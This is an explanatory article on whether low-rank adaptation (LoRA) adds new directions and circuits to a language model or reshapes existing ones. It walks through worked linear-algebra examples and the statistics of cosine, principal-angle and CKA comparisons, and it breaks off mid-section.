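# Does Low-Rank Adaptation Create New Mechanisms or Reshape Existing Ones? The Evidence from Geometry and Causal Analysis

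## Low-rank adaptation and the two hypotheses

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a method for fine-tuning a large neural network, usually a language model, with a small fraction of the usual resources. An engineer freezes the model's existing weights and trains a much smaller set of numbers that modify their effect. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced the method at Microsoft in *LoRA*, and it is now a common way to adapt a general model to a specialized task.

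Researchers disagree about what the training does inside the model. Some hold that the small update gives the model internal directions or circuits it lacked, while others hold that it mostly strengthens and rewires what pretraining had already put there. Hu and colleagues closed their paper by calling the mechanism "far from clear".

The answer matters to anyone who fine-tunes a model, because LoRA often improves results in the training domain but worsens them elsewhere. *From Behavior to Geometry* (Wang, He and Ling, 2026) attributes that trade-off to new directions the adapter learns. If they are right, an engineer might get better results by changing which layers the adapter modifies. The answer also matters to anyone who inspects a tuned model, because monitoring tools built on the base model are designed to detect directions the base model uses and could miss a behaviour that depends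 on a direction the adapter has added.

### What LoRA changes

A transformer language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds its output to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another's, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at a single position. The stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so different layers can store different information in separate subspaces.

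The reading and writing happen through weight matrices. A weight matrix W is a grid of numbers that turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx. If input and output both have 4,096 dimensions, the grid holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights, and a large model contains hundreds of such grids. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. LoRA leaves W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

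W + (α/r)BA

Here A has r rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and r columns. The engineer chooses r, the rank. At rank 8, each thin matrix holds 32,768 numbers, so LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, a 256-fold reduction. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, LoRA trains r(m + n) numbers instead of mn. The constant α scales the update. With the common Adam optimiser, changing α has roughly the same effect as changing the learning rate.

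Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the product BA is zero and the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the base model. After training, the engineer can add the update to W, so that the tuned model runs no slower than the original, or keep it separate and swap adapters between tasks. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on two kinds of attention matrix and cut a saved checkpoint from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

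The update is easiest to follow at rank 1, where A is a single row a and B is a single column b. The update takes the dot product of a with the input, which measures how much of the direction a the input contains, and adds b times that number to the output. Rank 8 allows eight such pairs, each with its own input direction and output direction. Many choices of A and B give the same product, so researchers usually compare the subspaces that the pairs span rather than the individual pairs.

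The two matrices, A and B, may not matter equally. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews work in which A acts mainly as a feature extractor and B as a task-specific projector. In one method it covers, researchers froze a random A and trained only B, and the model's performance was maintained. The adaptation could then depend on the output directions, while the input patterns are fairly arbitrary. A claim that an adapter has found "new directions" should therefore specify whether it means input or output directions.

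### Directions, circuits and patching

Singular value decomposition breaks any matrix into independent channels, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. The directions are called singular vectors, and the strengths are called singular values. For example, a matrix that triples east–west distances on a map and halves north–south distances has singular vectors pointing east and north, with singular values of 3 and 0.5. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has 4,096 such channels, and those with the largest singular values have the largest effect on its output.

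Singular vectors describe a matrix and do not depend on the text the model is processing, whereas a discriminative direction describes activations, the vectors the model computes on particular text. Suppose a researcher collects a few hundred sentences with the word "bank", half about rivers and half about money, and records the residual stream at that word in one layer. If the river sentences score low along some direction and the money sentences score high, that direction is discriminative for the two senses. This does not prove that the model uses the direction, because the information might be present in the stream without any later layer acting on it.

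A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that performs a task. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a made-up example for the prompt "Nobel Peace", which a model should complete with "Prize". One attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the combination and raises the score of "Prize". The head and the neuron are nodes of the circuit, and the connection between them is an edge. Researchers seldom claim that a circuit they report is the smallest that can perform the task.

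To find circuits, researchers use activation patching. They replace an internal activation with one from another run and check whether the output changes. For example, they might run a model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations, then run it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrite one activation with the corresponding saved one. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark. Repeating this over layers and positions maps where the information travels.

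The choice of which run to overwrite determines what the test shows. Restoring a correct activation in a corrupted run shows what is *sufficient* to bring the behaviour back, while corrupting an activation in a correct run shows what is *necessary* to keep it. In the Nobel example, restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", but restoring the attention head alone does nothing, because the word "Peace" is still missing. Corrupting either one breaks the answer. A researcher who ran only the restoring test would leave the head out of the circuit. If a different test later found the head in a tuned model, she might mistake it for something fine-tuning had created.

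Fine-tuning research also needs a form of activation patching that uses two models. *Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes this cross-model form from the standard one, which compares two inputs in a single model. Cross-model patching holds the input fixed and copies activations from the tuned model into a run of the base model. If the base model then does better, its own later layers can already use what the tuned component supplies.

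### Extension and reuse

Under the extension hypothesis, an adapter adds directions or circuits that the base model did not use for the task, while under the reuse hypothesis, it works with those the model already has. Hu and colleagues gave an early version of the reuse hypothesis in the original LoRA paper, where they concluded that the update amplifies features that pretraining had produced but not emphasised.

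Reuse covers three different changes, and the map matrix can illustrate each of them.

- *Amplifying* raises the strength of an existing channel. If the north–south value goes from 0.5 to 5, north becomes the dominant direction, yet neither singular vector has moved.
- *Rotating* turns an existing direction. The northward channel now points somewhat east of north, and anyone comparing the two matrices would still recognise it.
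- *Reconnecting* joins existing parts in a new way. Inputs that point east now also produce output that points north. In a whole model, a component starts to use the output of another that it used to ignore.

Showing extension on the same map would require a third dimension, height. The base matrix's outputs all lie flat on the map, but with the update, some inputs produce outputs that point upwards.

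The border between amplifying and extending is not sharp, though. If the base matrix did produce height, but with a strength of only 0.001, strengthening it could count as either. In one layer of GPT-3, at rank 4, Hu and colleagues measured an update more than 21 times as strong as the base matrix along the same directions. They call this amplification, but someone else could fairly say that directions too weak to matter had become usable for the first time. Choosing between the hypotheses depends partly on how weak a direction must be to count as absent.

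The two hypotheses lead to different expectations for the weights and activations. If adaptation extends the model with new mechanisms, the tuned weight matrix should have strong singular vectors that resemble none in the base matrix. If it reshapes existing mechanisms, it could amplify, rotate or reconnect them. Amplifying keeps the old singular vectors but changes their strengths, rotating turns them by moderate angles, and reconnecting puts old input and output directions in new pairs. In the activations, extension should cause the tuned model to separate the task's classes along a direction where the base model shows almost no separation on the same text. Amplifying should widen a gap that already existed in the base model, and rotating should tilt it. Reconnecting should cause a distinction found in one place in the base model to appear in other layers or at other tokens.

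If the extension hypothesis is right, the tuned model's circuit should include components that don't contribute to the task in the base model, and the tuned model should lose its gains without them. If the reuse hypothesis is right, the base model's circuit should account for most of the tuned model's performance, perhaps with stronger signals or altered connections. Cross-model patching should then also improve the base model's performance.

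Expectations about transfer are much looser, and poor transfer alone cannot distinguish the two hypotheses. Under extension, a new direction is learned from one domain's data and may reflect whatever separated the classes there, so text from other domains may not activate it. But it may also capture what the task requires in every domain. An amplified direction formed during pretraining on broad text, so it might be expected to keep its meaning across domains. However, pretraining can also leave a model with shortcuts that work only on some kinds of text, and an adapter may amplify one of those.

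### Four meanings of "new"

Much of the disagreement depends on what "new" means. Researchers apply the word to at least four things: a singular vector in a weight matrix, a direction in the activations, a component in a circuit, and an ability in the model's behaviour. Any of these can be new when the others are not.

A new singular vector does not necessarily support the new ability. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) found strong singular vectors in LoRA-tuned matrices that resembled none in the base matrices, and named them intruder dimensions. Performance on the fine-tuning task barely fell when they scaled these vectors down, so it evidently did not depend on most of their strength.

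An adapter can also change a model's weights without putting a new direction into the residual stream. An attention head's query matrix helps determine which tokens the head draws on, while other matrices determine what it copies from them. Elhage and colleagues show that these two operations are separable. An adapter could therefore add an entirely new singular vector to a query matrix, and the only immediate effect could be that an existing head copies the same kind of information from a better-chosen token. A researcher studying the weights would correctly report extension, and one tracing the circuit would correctly report reuse, because they measured different things.

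The reverse can also happen. Because later layers process the sum of everything before them, a modest amplification in an early layer can push neurons in a later layer past their activation thresholds. The classes may then separate in that later layer along a direction the base model never used there, even though the layer's weights are unchanged.

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) gave the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model short texts about which object is in which box and asked for the contents of one box. The base model answered 66% of the questions correctly, and a version that other researchers had tuned on arithmetic with LoRA answered 82%. The base model's circuit for the task consists of 72 attention heads, and those heads alone reached 73% in the tuned model. When Prakash and colleagues searched the tuned model afresh, they found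 a circuit of 175 heads that contained roughly all of the old one. They interpret the result as enhancement of an existing mechanism, which is consistent with the 73%. But the tuned model needs something beyond the old circuit to reach its full score, so whether tuning added a new component is a matter of degree here.

The choice of task also affects the answer. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) object in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that earlier circuit studies often chose tasks the base model could already do well, where fine-tuning can do little except enhance existing mechanisms. They used LoRA on mathematical tasks with low starting accuracy and found that the circuit's edges changed two to three times as much as its nodes. The large gain in ability therefore came with mostly old components and many new links. Wang and colleagues describe the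 outcome as a new circuit, though by the definitions above it is closer to reconnecting, a form of reuse.

Their tasks still involved numbers and operations that had appeared in the base models' pretraining data. Hu and colleagues considered a harder case as a thought experiment, in which the task is in a different language from the one used for pretraining. They did not expect a small rank to be enough in that case, and thought that retraining the entire model could certainly do better.

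## What a low-rank update can add in principle

In a LoRA update, the matrix A maps the layer's input h to r numbers, and B maps those numbers to a correction that is added to the layer's output. Two inputs that give the same r numbers therefore get the same correction, however much they differ otherwise.

A single low-rank update can use only the information about the text that its layer's input, h, contains. If earlier layers have discarded the difference between the two senses of "bank", no choice of A can recover it, although an adapter in an earlier layer might preserve it. The update can, however, read directions in h that W maps to zero, which always exist when W has more inputs than outputs. It can also easily produce a new output direction, because training can point the columns of B at any direction, including one in which W writes almost nothing.

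### The same signal in an old or a new direction

A base matrix W with two inputs and three outputs can show the difference. Let its rows be (10, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). W multiplies the first input by 10 and sends it to the first output, passes the second input unchanged to the second output, and writes nothing to the third. Suppose two senses of a word differ only in the second input, which is 1 for one sense and −1 for the other. W already separates them, but only by a distance of 2, while it multiplies any variation in the first input by 10.

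A rank-1 update can strengthen the separation in several ways. In each case below, A is the row (0, 1), which selects the second input, and only B differs. The last column gives the cosine similarity between the old and tuned output directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

| Change to the second column of W | Resulting column | Distance between senses | Cosine with old direction |
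|---|---|---|---|
| None (base matrix) | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Add 9 to the middle entry | (0, 10, 0) | 20 | 1 |
| Add 6.4 to the middle and bottom entries | (0, 7.4, 6.4) | 19.6 | 0.76 |
| Add 9 to the bottom entry | (0, 1, 9) | 18.1 | 0.11 |

Adding 9 to the middle entry amplifies an existing output direction. Both singular values are then 10, so the singular vectors are no longer unique, but the old pair is still valid. Adding 9 to the bottom entry instead gives a column of length √82, or about 9.06. Dividing by that length gives the tuned singular vector, (0, 0.11, 0.99), which is almost 84 degrees from the old one. Shuttleworth and colleagues would call this new vector an intruder dimension. Splitting the change between the two entries produces a rotation.

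The base matrix and all three updates carry the same class information, because the output determines the second input exactly. The updates change how strong the signal is and where a later layer has to read it. For example, adding 9 to the bottom entry changes nothing for a later layer that reads only the second output, but a layer that reads the third now receives a signal where it previously received zero.

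The cosine depends on the size of the update as well as its direction. Adding only 0.5 to the bottom entry would leave the cosine at 0.89, which looks like a slight rotation. The update writes in the same place as before, but the old signal still dominates the column. A low cosine also means less in a real model, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

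Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, found the same contrast in real weights by building artificial updates of equal size for about 24 matrices of a Qwen model. Every matrix acquired an intruder dimension when they concentrated the update in a random direction. When they concentrated it along one of the base matrix's weaker singular vectors, a large new singular value appeared at about the same update strength, but the base matrix already had its vector.

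### Does LoRA leave the pretrained output space?

In *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a single algebraic property determines whether adaptation damages a model. That property is whether the update preserves a weight matrix's span, the set of all outputs the matrix can produce. Their method, GAIN, learns one scaling factor for each input of the matrix instead of adding BA. Scaling the inputs by nonzero factors leaves the span unchanged, whereas W + BA may produce outputs outside it. They conclude that additive updates cause forgetting by leaving the pretrained output space, and that scaling prevents this by construction.

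The statement about scaling is correct, but the contrast with LoRA disappears if W has full rank and at least as many inputs as outputs. Its output singular vectors then span the whole output space, so B cannot write anything outside their span. The matrices that write to the residual stream usually have this shape. In GPT-2, for example, the attention output matrix is square, and the second MLP matrix has four times as many inputs as outputs. In the worked example, the third output was unreachable only because W had fewer inputs than outputs.

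The argument still partly holds for individual attention heads. In GPT-2 Large, each head supplies 64 of the 1,280 inputs to the output matrix, so alone it can write only to a subspace of the residual stream with at most 64 dimensions. Unlike GAIN, LoRA could let the head write outside that subspace.

Wang, Gu and Huang (2025), in *VeFA*, offer a way to repair the argument. They point out that a pretrained matrix typically has full rank, but its weakest singular values are tiny, for example 0.00001. They therefore keep only the strongest singular vectors, enough to reach a chosen share of the sum of the squared singular values. A tuned direction counts as new if almost none of it lies in the span of those vectors. When they projected LoRA updates onto this span, performance on other tasks often partly recovered, which suggests that the part of the update outside the span causes some of the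 drop in performance.

However, the verdict now depends on the cut-off, so the researcher has to choose how weak a direction must be to count as absent. In the worked example, the squared singular values are 100 and 1. A cut-off of 99.5% keeps both directions, so amplifying the second counts as reuse. But a cut-off of 99% keeps only the first, because 100/101 is slightly more than 99%, so amplifying the second counts as something new.

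Xie and Alanwar raise a different objection, that the span argument can't distinguish LoRA from full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning also adds a matrix to W, with no limit on its rank, so it can leave the span at least as easily. Yao and colleagues accept this and put both methods in the same class. But because both methods can leave the span, that ability can't explain why they change the weights so differently. When Xie and Alanwar fully fine-tuned a Qwen and a Llama model, at most 0.5% of the matrices acquired an intruder dimension. The changes were spread over roughly 350 to 400 directions per matrix, each too weak to stand out, whereas LoRA concentrates a comparable change in at most r directions.

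Yao and colleagues also report experiments, and these give the span a weaker role than their theory does. They adapted five models to eight domains in turn and measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. A version of GAIN that also scales the MLP lowered perplexity on the earlier domains by 7% to 13%, while LoRA raised it by 18% to 36%. That is a large gap, but two other results from GPT-2 Large separate forgetting from the span:

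- At ten times the usual learning rate, the same version of GAIN *raised* perplexity on earlier domains by 13.5%, although scaling still could not take it outside the span. Yao and colleagues attribute this to scaling factors that turned negative.
- LoRA *lowered* perplexity on earlier domains by 13.7% when its training included a few examples from them, although it was still adding BA to the weights.

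So staying inside the span was neither sufficient to prevent forgetting nor necessary.

GAIN also shows how far a model can get by amplification alone. On GPT-2 Large, scaling cut perplexity in the domain being trained by 17.9% on average, compared with 21.4% for rank-1 LoRA. Even on German Wikipedia, which is far from the model's English pretraining data, scaling cut perplexity by 7.4%, within three points of LoRA. Much of what LoRA achieves on such text therefore doesn't require new directions. LoRA might still use them, since nothing in its training favours rescaling existing ones.

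### How much rank a new function needs

The analysis so far covers one matrix, but engineers usually adapt many layers at once, and small updates can add up. *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Zeng and Lee, 2023) calculates the rank needed to turn one network into another.

Their simplest case is a stack of L frozen linear layers, which LoRA has to adapt to match a single target matrix. Let E be the difference between the target and the product of the frozen matrices. If every layer gets an update of rank R, the adapters can jointly remove the RL largest components of E, so the smallest achievable error is its (RL + 1)th singular value. The match is exact once R is at least the rank of E divided by L. For example, rank-8 updates in 32 such layers can together make a change of rank 256.

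For fully connected networks with nonlinear layers, they show that an exact match is possible when

R ≥ width × (target depth ÷ frozen depth)

provided that the frozen depth is a multiple of the target depth and that training can also change the biases, the constants each layer adds to its output. A frozen network 4,096 units wide and 32 layers deep could thus imitate any two-layer network of the same width at rank 256. To imitate an arbitrary network of its own depth, it would need rank 4,096, which is no restriction at all. Below the required rank, Zeng and Lee bound the remaining error using the singular values that the adapters can't reach.

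This result holds with probability 1 even if the frozen weights are random. A random network has no learned circuits to reuse, so the adapters must build the target function, which takes about twice as many trained parameters as the target network has weights. This is the clearest demonstration that LoRA can, in principle, create a mechanism. By contrast, retraining every layer except the first can't make a random network match even a one-layer target, consistent with the earlier point that later layers can only use information that the first layer passes on.

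Zeng and Lee also prove that an adapter rank of half the embedding size is enough for a transformer to match any target transformer of the same size. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, that rank is 2,048. The proof leaves out skip connections, the links that create the residual stream, so it doesn't directly apply to real language models. All of these theorems establish only that a suitable adapter exists, not whether training would find it or how it would perform on new data.

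Engineers often use ranks such as 8 or 16, far below these worst-case thresholds. These ranks may be enough because, by the theorems, the required rank falls as the frozen network gets closer to the target. In Zeng and Lee's small experiments with networks 16 units wide, adapters on random networks needed rank 8 to bring the error close to zero, as predicted, and adapters on pretrained networks needed a lower rank. A low rank limits how many directions an update can add, but those directions can still be new. The worked example used rank 1 both to amplify an old direction and to create a new one, so the success of low ranks is not by itself support for reuse.

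### What the first training step writes

Training begins with B = 0, and a short calculation shows where the first step points. Write s for α/r, so that the adapted layer's output is z = Wh + sBAh. For each training example, let q be the gradient of the loss with respect to z, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each output coordinate increases. Averaging over examples, written E[ ], the chain rule gives

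gradient for A = s Bᵀ E[q hᵀ]

gradient for B = s E[q (Ah)ᵀ]

With B at zero, the gradient for A is zero too, so the random input directions stay where they are. The gradient for B is generally not zero, and a step of size η produces

B₁ = −ηs E[q (Ah)ᵀ]

Each column of B₁ is a weighted sum of the q vectors from the training examples, with weights given by Ah. The output directions therefore come from the data and the loss. The singular vectors of W don't appear in the formula, and it doesn't force the update to follow or avoid them.

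The rest of the base model does constrain the step, however. Backpropagation computes q through the later layers, so q has no component along an output direction to which those layers don't respond. In the worked example, the first step could write to the third output only if something downstream already responded to it. The first step can thus use a direction that W itself never used, but the base model must already be sensitive to that direction. The constraint can loosen once adapters in later layers have changed too. (It is exact for plain gradient descent. The Adam optimiser rescales each entry of the gradient, which can tilt the step.)

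The example also shows why the random start matters. Suppose that both senses are equally common and that the loss falls when the outputs for one sense move along a direction g and those for the other move along −g. The contributions from the first input cancel, leaving B₁ = ηs a₂ g, where a₂ is the second entry of A's single random row. The loss determines the output direction g, but how strongly the update responds to the signal that separates the senses depends on the random value of a₂. If a₂ were zero, B would still be zero after the first step.

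Subedi, Shen and Zhao (2026), in *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?*, use the same first-step analysis to determine when this randomness affects results. Under simplifying assumptions about the classes, the squared size of B's first gradient is proportional to the class signal that A's directions capture. In BERT-base, a small language model with 768 dimensions, eight random directions capture about 1% of that signal on average (8/768). The eight directions of greatest variance in the base model's activations capture up to 84%, depending on the task.

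To test whether this matters, they started A in those high-variance directions instead of random ones. Their method, PivotLoRA, also makes A's rows perpendicular and equal in length once during training, without changing the product BA. The advantage over ordinary LoRA shrank as the number of labelled examples grew:

| BERT-base training data | Average gain over LoRA (points) | Settings improved |
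|---|---|---|
| 16 to 64 examples | 6.9 | 18 of 18 |
| 128 or 256 examples | 3.2 | 11 of 12 |
| Full dataset | 0.4 | 3 of 6 |

This may be because A's gradient is proportional to B, which starts at zero, so A changes slowly and stays close to its initial value in a short training run. With more data, training lasts long enough for A to learn useful input directions.

Other researchers had attributed the gains from such starting points to larger updates rather than better directions. That explanation fits poorly here, because PivotLoRA starts with a smaller A than ordinary LoRA. In a separate control with 64 examples and the same learning rates, random directions scored 0.444 on a news classification task, while the high-variance directions scored 0.751. Across seven tasks, a small sample, the share of class signal captured at the start correlated strongly with the gain (r = 0.93). The approach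 gave almost no benefit for summarization with GPT-2, so scarce data alone doesn't make the starting directions matter.

These results favour reuse of input directions, at least when data are scarce, because an adapter learns better if it starts by reading directions that are already prominent in the base model. They do not show whether adapters also reuse output directions, because B starts at zero in every run and the loss determines which directions it writes to. The algebra permits both extension and reuse, so only measurements of trained adapters can show which one occurs.

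## How orthogonality is measured and what it shows

One way to look for a new direction in a trained adapter is to measure the angle between the direction that separates the task's classes in the base model and the one that separates them in the tuned model. The two directions can be compared because the adapter starts from the base model's weights, so the two residual streams share their coordinates. A small angle suggests reuse, and an angle near 90 degrees suggests extension. But two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also usually about 90 degrees apart, and two estimates of the same direction can be almost as far apart when the sample is small.

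### Estimating a discriminative direction

In the "bank" example, let h be the activation vector at that word in one layer. A researcher can use several methods to estimate the direction that separates the two senses.

- *Difference of class means.* She averages the vectors for each sense and subtracts one average from the other: δ = μ₁ − μ₂.
- *Linear discriminant.* She computes w = Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the covariance matrix within each sense. This tilts the direction away from dimensions that vary for reasons unrelated to the sense.
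- *Trained probe.* She trains a simple classifier, such as logistic regression, to predict the sense from the score w·h, and takes its weights w as the direction.

The difference of means is the direction in which the activations move when the sense changes, while the discriminant and the probe estimate the direction that best distinguishes the senses. These directions can differ a lot. Suppose the means for the two senses differ by 1 in one dimension and not at all in another, and that within each sense both dimensions have unit variance and a correlation of 0.8. Then the difference of means, δ, is (1, 0), but the discriminant points along (1, −0.8), because subtracting the other dimension cancels some of the noise. The angle between them is 39 degrees, even though both come from the same model and sentences. Comparing a difference of means in the base model with a probe in the tuned model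 could therefore show a rotation that fine-tuning did not cause.

With 4,096 dimensions, 400 sentences are too few for the estimated Σ to have an inverse, so the researcher has to regularise it, for example by adding a constant to its diagonal. A probe with 4,096 weights can also separate almost any 400 points perfectly, even with random labels, so its accuracy is informative only on sentences it was not trained on.

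### Cosine, principal angles and CKA

For two directions u and v, the usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity ignores length, so pure amplification gives a cosine of 1. For differences of means, the length is worth keeping. If the base model's difference of means has length 5 and its cosine with the tuned direction is 0.2, the base model already separates the senses weakly along the tuned direction, by 5 × 0.2 = 1.

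If the classes differ along several directions, the researcher can compare subspaces by their principal angles. Aubrun (2021), in *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections*, defines them by choosing perpendicular unit vectors in each subspace so that each vector overlaps with at most one partner in the other subspace. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, then

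cos θᵢ = the i-th singular value of Q₁ᵀQ₂

Principal angles weight every direction equally, whether it accounts for most of the variance in the activations or almost none, so the result depends on how many directions the researcher includes.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares all the activations at once. Let X and Y hold the base and tuned activations for the same n sentences, one row per sentence, with the average of each column subtracted. Then

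CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing neural networks, and a survey, *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), counts it among the most widely used measures. The score is itself a cosine, but between two tables of similarities. Each table records how alike every pair of sentences is in one model.

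CKA ignores rotations by design, because Kornblith and colleagues wanted to match layers of networks that had started from different random weights. That makes it a poor test for new directions. If fine-tuning moves the base model's only signal from dimension 1 to dimension 2, the cosine between the two directions is 0, but the CKA is 1. CKA also gives most weight to the directions with the most variance. If the adapter adds a new direction that is uncorrelated with the rest and has a tenth of the variance of the base model's strongest direction, CKA falls only from 1 to about 0.995, so a high score doesn't rule out extension.

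### What chance alone produces

If u and v are random unit vectors in d dimensions, we can rotate the coordinates so that v lies along the first axis. Their cosine is then the first coordinate of u. The squares of u's d coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. A typical cosine is therefore 1/√d. For d = 4,096, that is 1/64, or about 0.016, which is an angle of 89.1 degrees.

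Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, prove that the angles between random directions in d dimensions form a bell curve around 90 degrees that narrows as d grows. With 4,096 dimensions, 95% of random pairs fall between 88.2 and 91.8 degrees. An angle of 84 degrees is therefore strong evidence that two directions are related, even though it is close to 90. Its cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero, the average for random pairs.

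Researchers often compare one direction with a large set and report the best match, which raises the chance level. Each random cosine is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√d, and the probability that it exceeds t standard deviations falls roughly as e^(−t²/2). Among N vectors, the largest cosine should be near the point where N e^(−t²/2) = 1, so t = √(2 ln N) and

expected best match ≈ √(2 ln N / d)

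This approximation slightly overestimates the true value. For 16,384 vectors in 3,584 dimensions, it gives 0.074, while a more exact calculation gives 0.067. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) reports an average best match of about 0.071 for a comparison of that size on Gemma-2-9B. However, it lists the chance level as roughly zero, which is correct only for a single pair of vectors.

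A vector can also have a low cosine with every vector in a set and still lie in the space they span, as Shuttleworth and colleagues note about their own test for intruder dimensions. For example, a vector with the same value in all 4,096 coordinates has a cosine of 0.016 with each axis, although it is a multiple of their sum.

The chance level for subspaces depends on their size. On average, a random k-dimensional subspace captures k/d of the squared length of any unit vector, so the squared cosines of the principal angles average k/d as well. Aubrun derives the whole distribution for large random subspaces. If both have dimension k, the angles run from

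arccos(2√(α(1 − α))) to 90 degrees, where α = k/d

for k up to half of d. With 256 directions in 3,584 dimensions, the angles run from 59 to 90 degrees and average about 77. When k is half of d, they spread evenly from 0 to 90 degrees. A researcher who keeps that many directions will find some almost perfectly shared ones in pure noise.

CKA errs in the opposite direction. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) shows that standard CKA approaches 1 for unrelated data when there are many more dimensions than examples. The paper quotes an approximation that reduces to d/(d + n + 1) when both sets of activations have d dimensions and n examples. With 4,096 dimensions and 400 sentences, this gives 0.91.

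They also compared image-recognition networks with fMRI and MEG brain recordings of people who had viewed the same images. When they shuffled the recordings so that none matched its image, standard CKA barely fell for fMRI and did not fall at all for MEG. A debiased version, which ranges from −1 to 1, correctly gave about zero for the shuffled data. A researcher with 400 sentences could therefore find both "nearly orthogonal" directions and "nearly identical" representations in the same random numbers.

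All these chance levels assume every direction is equally likely, but real activations vary much more along some directions than others. If 50 of the 4,096 dimensions hold half the variance, two directions drawn at random from that distribution have a typical cosine of 0.07 instead of 0.016. It is safer to measure the chance level on the actual activations by shuffling the sense labels many times and re-estimating the direction each time.

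### One direction that looks like two

Even if fine-tuning changes nothing, two estimates of a direction will differ because they come from different sentences. Suppose the true difference between the class means has length 5, and activations have unit variance around their class mean in each of 4,096 dimensions. With 200 sentences per class, each estimated class mean has an error variance of 1/200 per dimension, so the estimated difference has an error variance of 2/200 = 0.01 per dimension, or about 41 in total. The squared length of the true difference is 25, so most of the estimated vector's expected squared length comes from noise.

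Two independent estimates share the true part but not the noise. Their dot product is about 25, and each has a squared length of about 25 + 41, which gives

expected cosine ≈ 25 / (25 + 41) = 0.38

That is an angle of 68 degrees between two estimates of the same direction. The sample needed to bring them close together is large:

| Sentences per class | Expected cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.13 | 82° |
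| 200 | 0.38 | 68° |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 41° |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 26° |

High classification accuracy doesn't rule out a noisy estimate. With 200 sentences per class, either estimate would still sort about 94% of new sentences correctly, because its noise mostly averages out on them.

The problem is worse when the base model's signal is weak, which is just when the choice between extension and reuse is most interesting. Suppose the gap between the senses is 2 in the base model and 5 in the tuned model, along exactly the same direction. This is pure amplification. With 200 separate sentences per class for each model, the expected cosine is

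(2 × 5) / √((4 + 41)(25 + 41)) = 0.18

or 79 degrees. A researcher who saw only the angle would probably call the direction new.

Using the same sentences for both models creates the opposite error by raising the estimated cosine. A sentence that is unusual in the base model will probably be unusual in the tuned model too, so the two estimates share much of their noise. If they shared all of it, two truly perpendicular directions, each with a gap of 5, would have an expected cosine of 41/66, or about 0.62.

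A split-half baseline deals with both errors. The researcher divides the sentences into two halves and estimates the direction in each model on each half. The cosine between the two base estimates shows how reliable the base direction is, and the two tuned estimates do the same for the tuned direction. She then compares the base estimate from one half with the tuned estimate from the other, so that they have no sentences in common, and divides by the reliabilities:

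corrected cosine = cos(base, tuned) / √(cos(base, base′) × cos(tuned, tuned′))

In the amplification example, with 200 sentences per class in each half, the two reliabilities are 0.09 and 0.38. The corrected cosine is 0.18/√(0.09 × 0.38), which is 1 apart from rounding, so the apparent rotation disappears. The correction requires all the estimates to use the same number of sentences. It is useless when a reliability is close to zero, because it divides one noisy number by another, and the data can't show whether the direction is old or new.

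### The choice of inner product

The angle between two vectors also depends on how the researcher measures lengths. Suppose the activations have a variance of 100 in one dimension and 1 in another, and the two vectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The ordinary dot product makes them perpendicular. But if they are the weights of two probes, both probes mostly measure the first dimension, and their scores have a correlation of 0.98. If the vectors are instead differences of class means, the researcher might first *whiten* the activations, or rescale them so that every direction has unit variance. The vectors then become (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), which point in almost opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.98.

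Kornblith and colleagues argue that scale carries information, because networks that start from different random weights end up with similar high-variance directions. The reasonable argument for ignoring scale is that if a linear transformation stretches a layer's activations, the next layer's weights can undo it, so the network computes the same thing. But Kornblith and colleagues also prove that a measure unaffected by every invertible linear transformation can't distinguish between representations once these have at least as many independent dimensions as there are examples. With 400 sentences in 4,096 dimensions, for example, full whitening leaves no differences to measure.

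LoRA further weakens the case for ignoring scale, because the base weights in later layers stay frozen and only those layers' low-rank updates can compensate for a stretch. The raw dot product is therefore a sensible default, but a claim of a new direction is much more convincing if it also holds under regularised whitening.

### Removing a direction and swapping values

Even a perfectly estimated direction may be one that the model doesn't use, so a researcher also has to intervene. For a direction v of length 1, she can remove it from an activation h:

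h − (v·h)v

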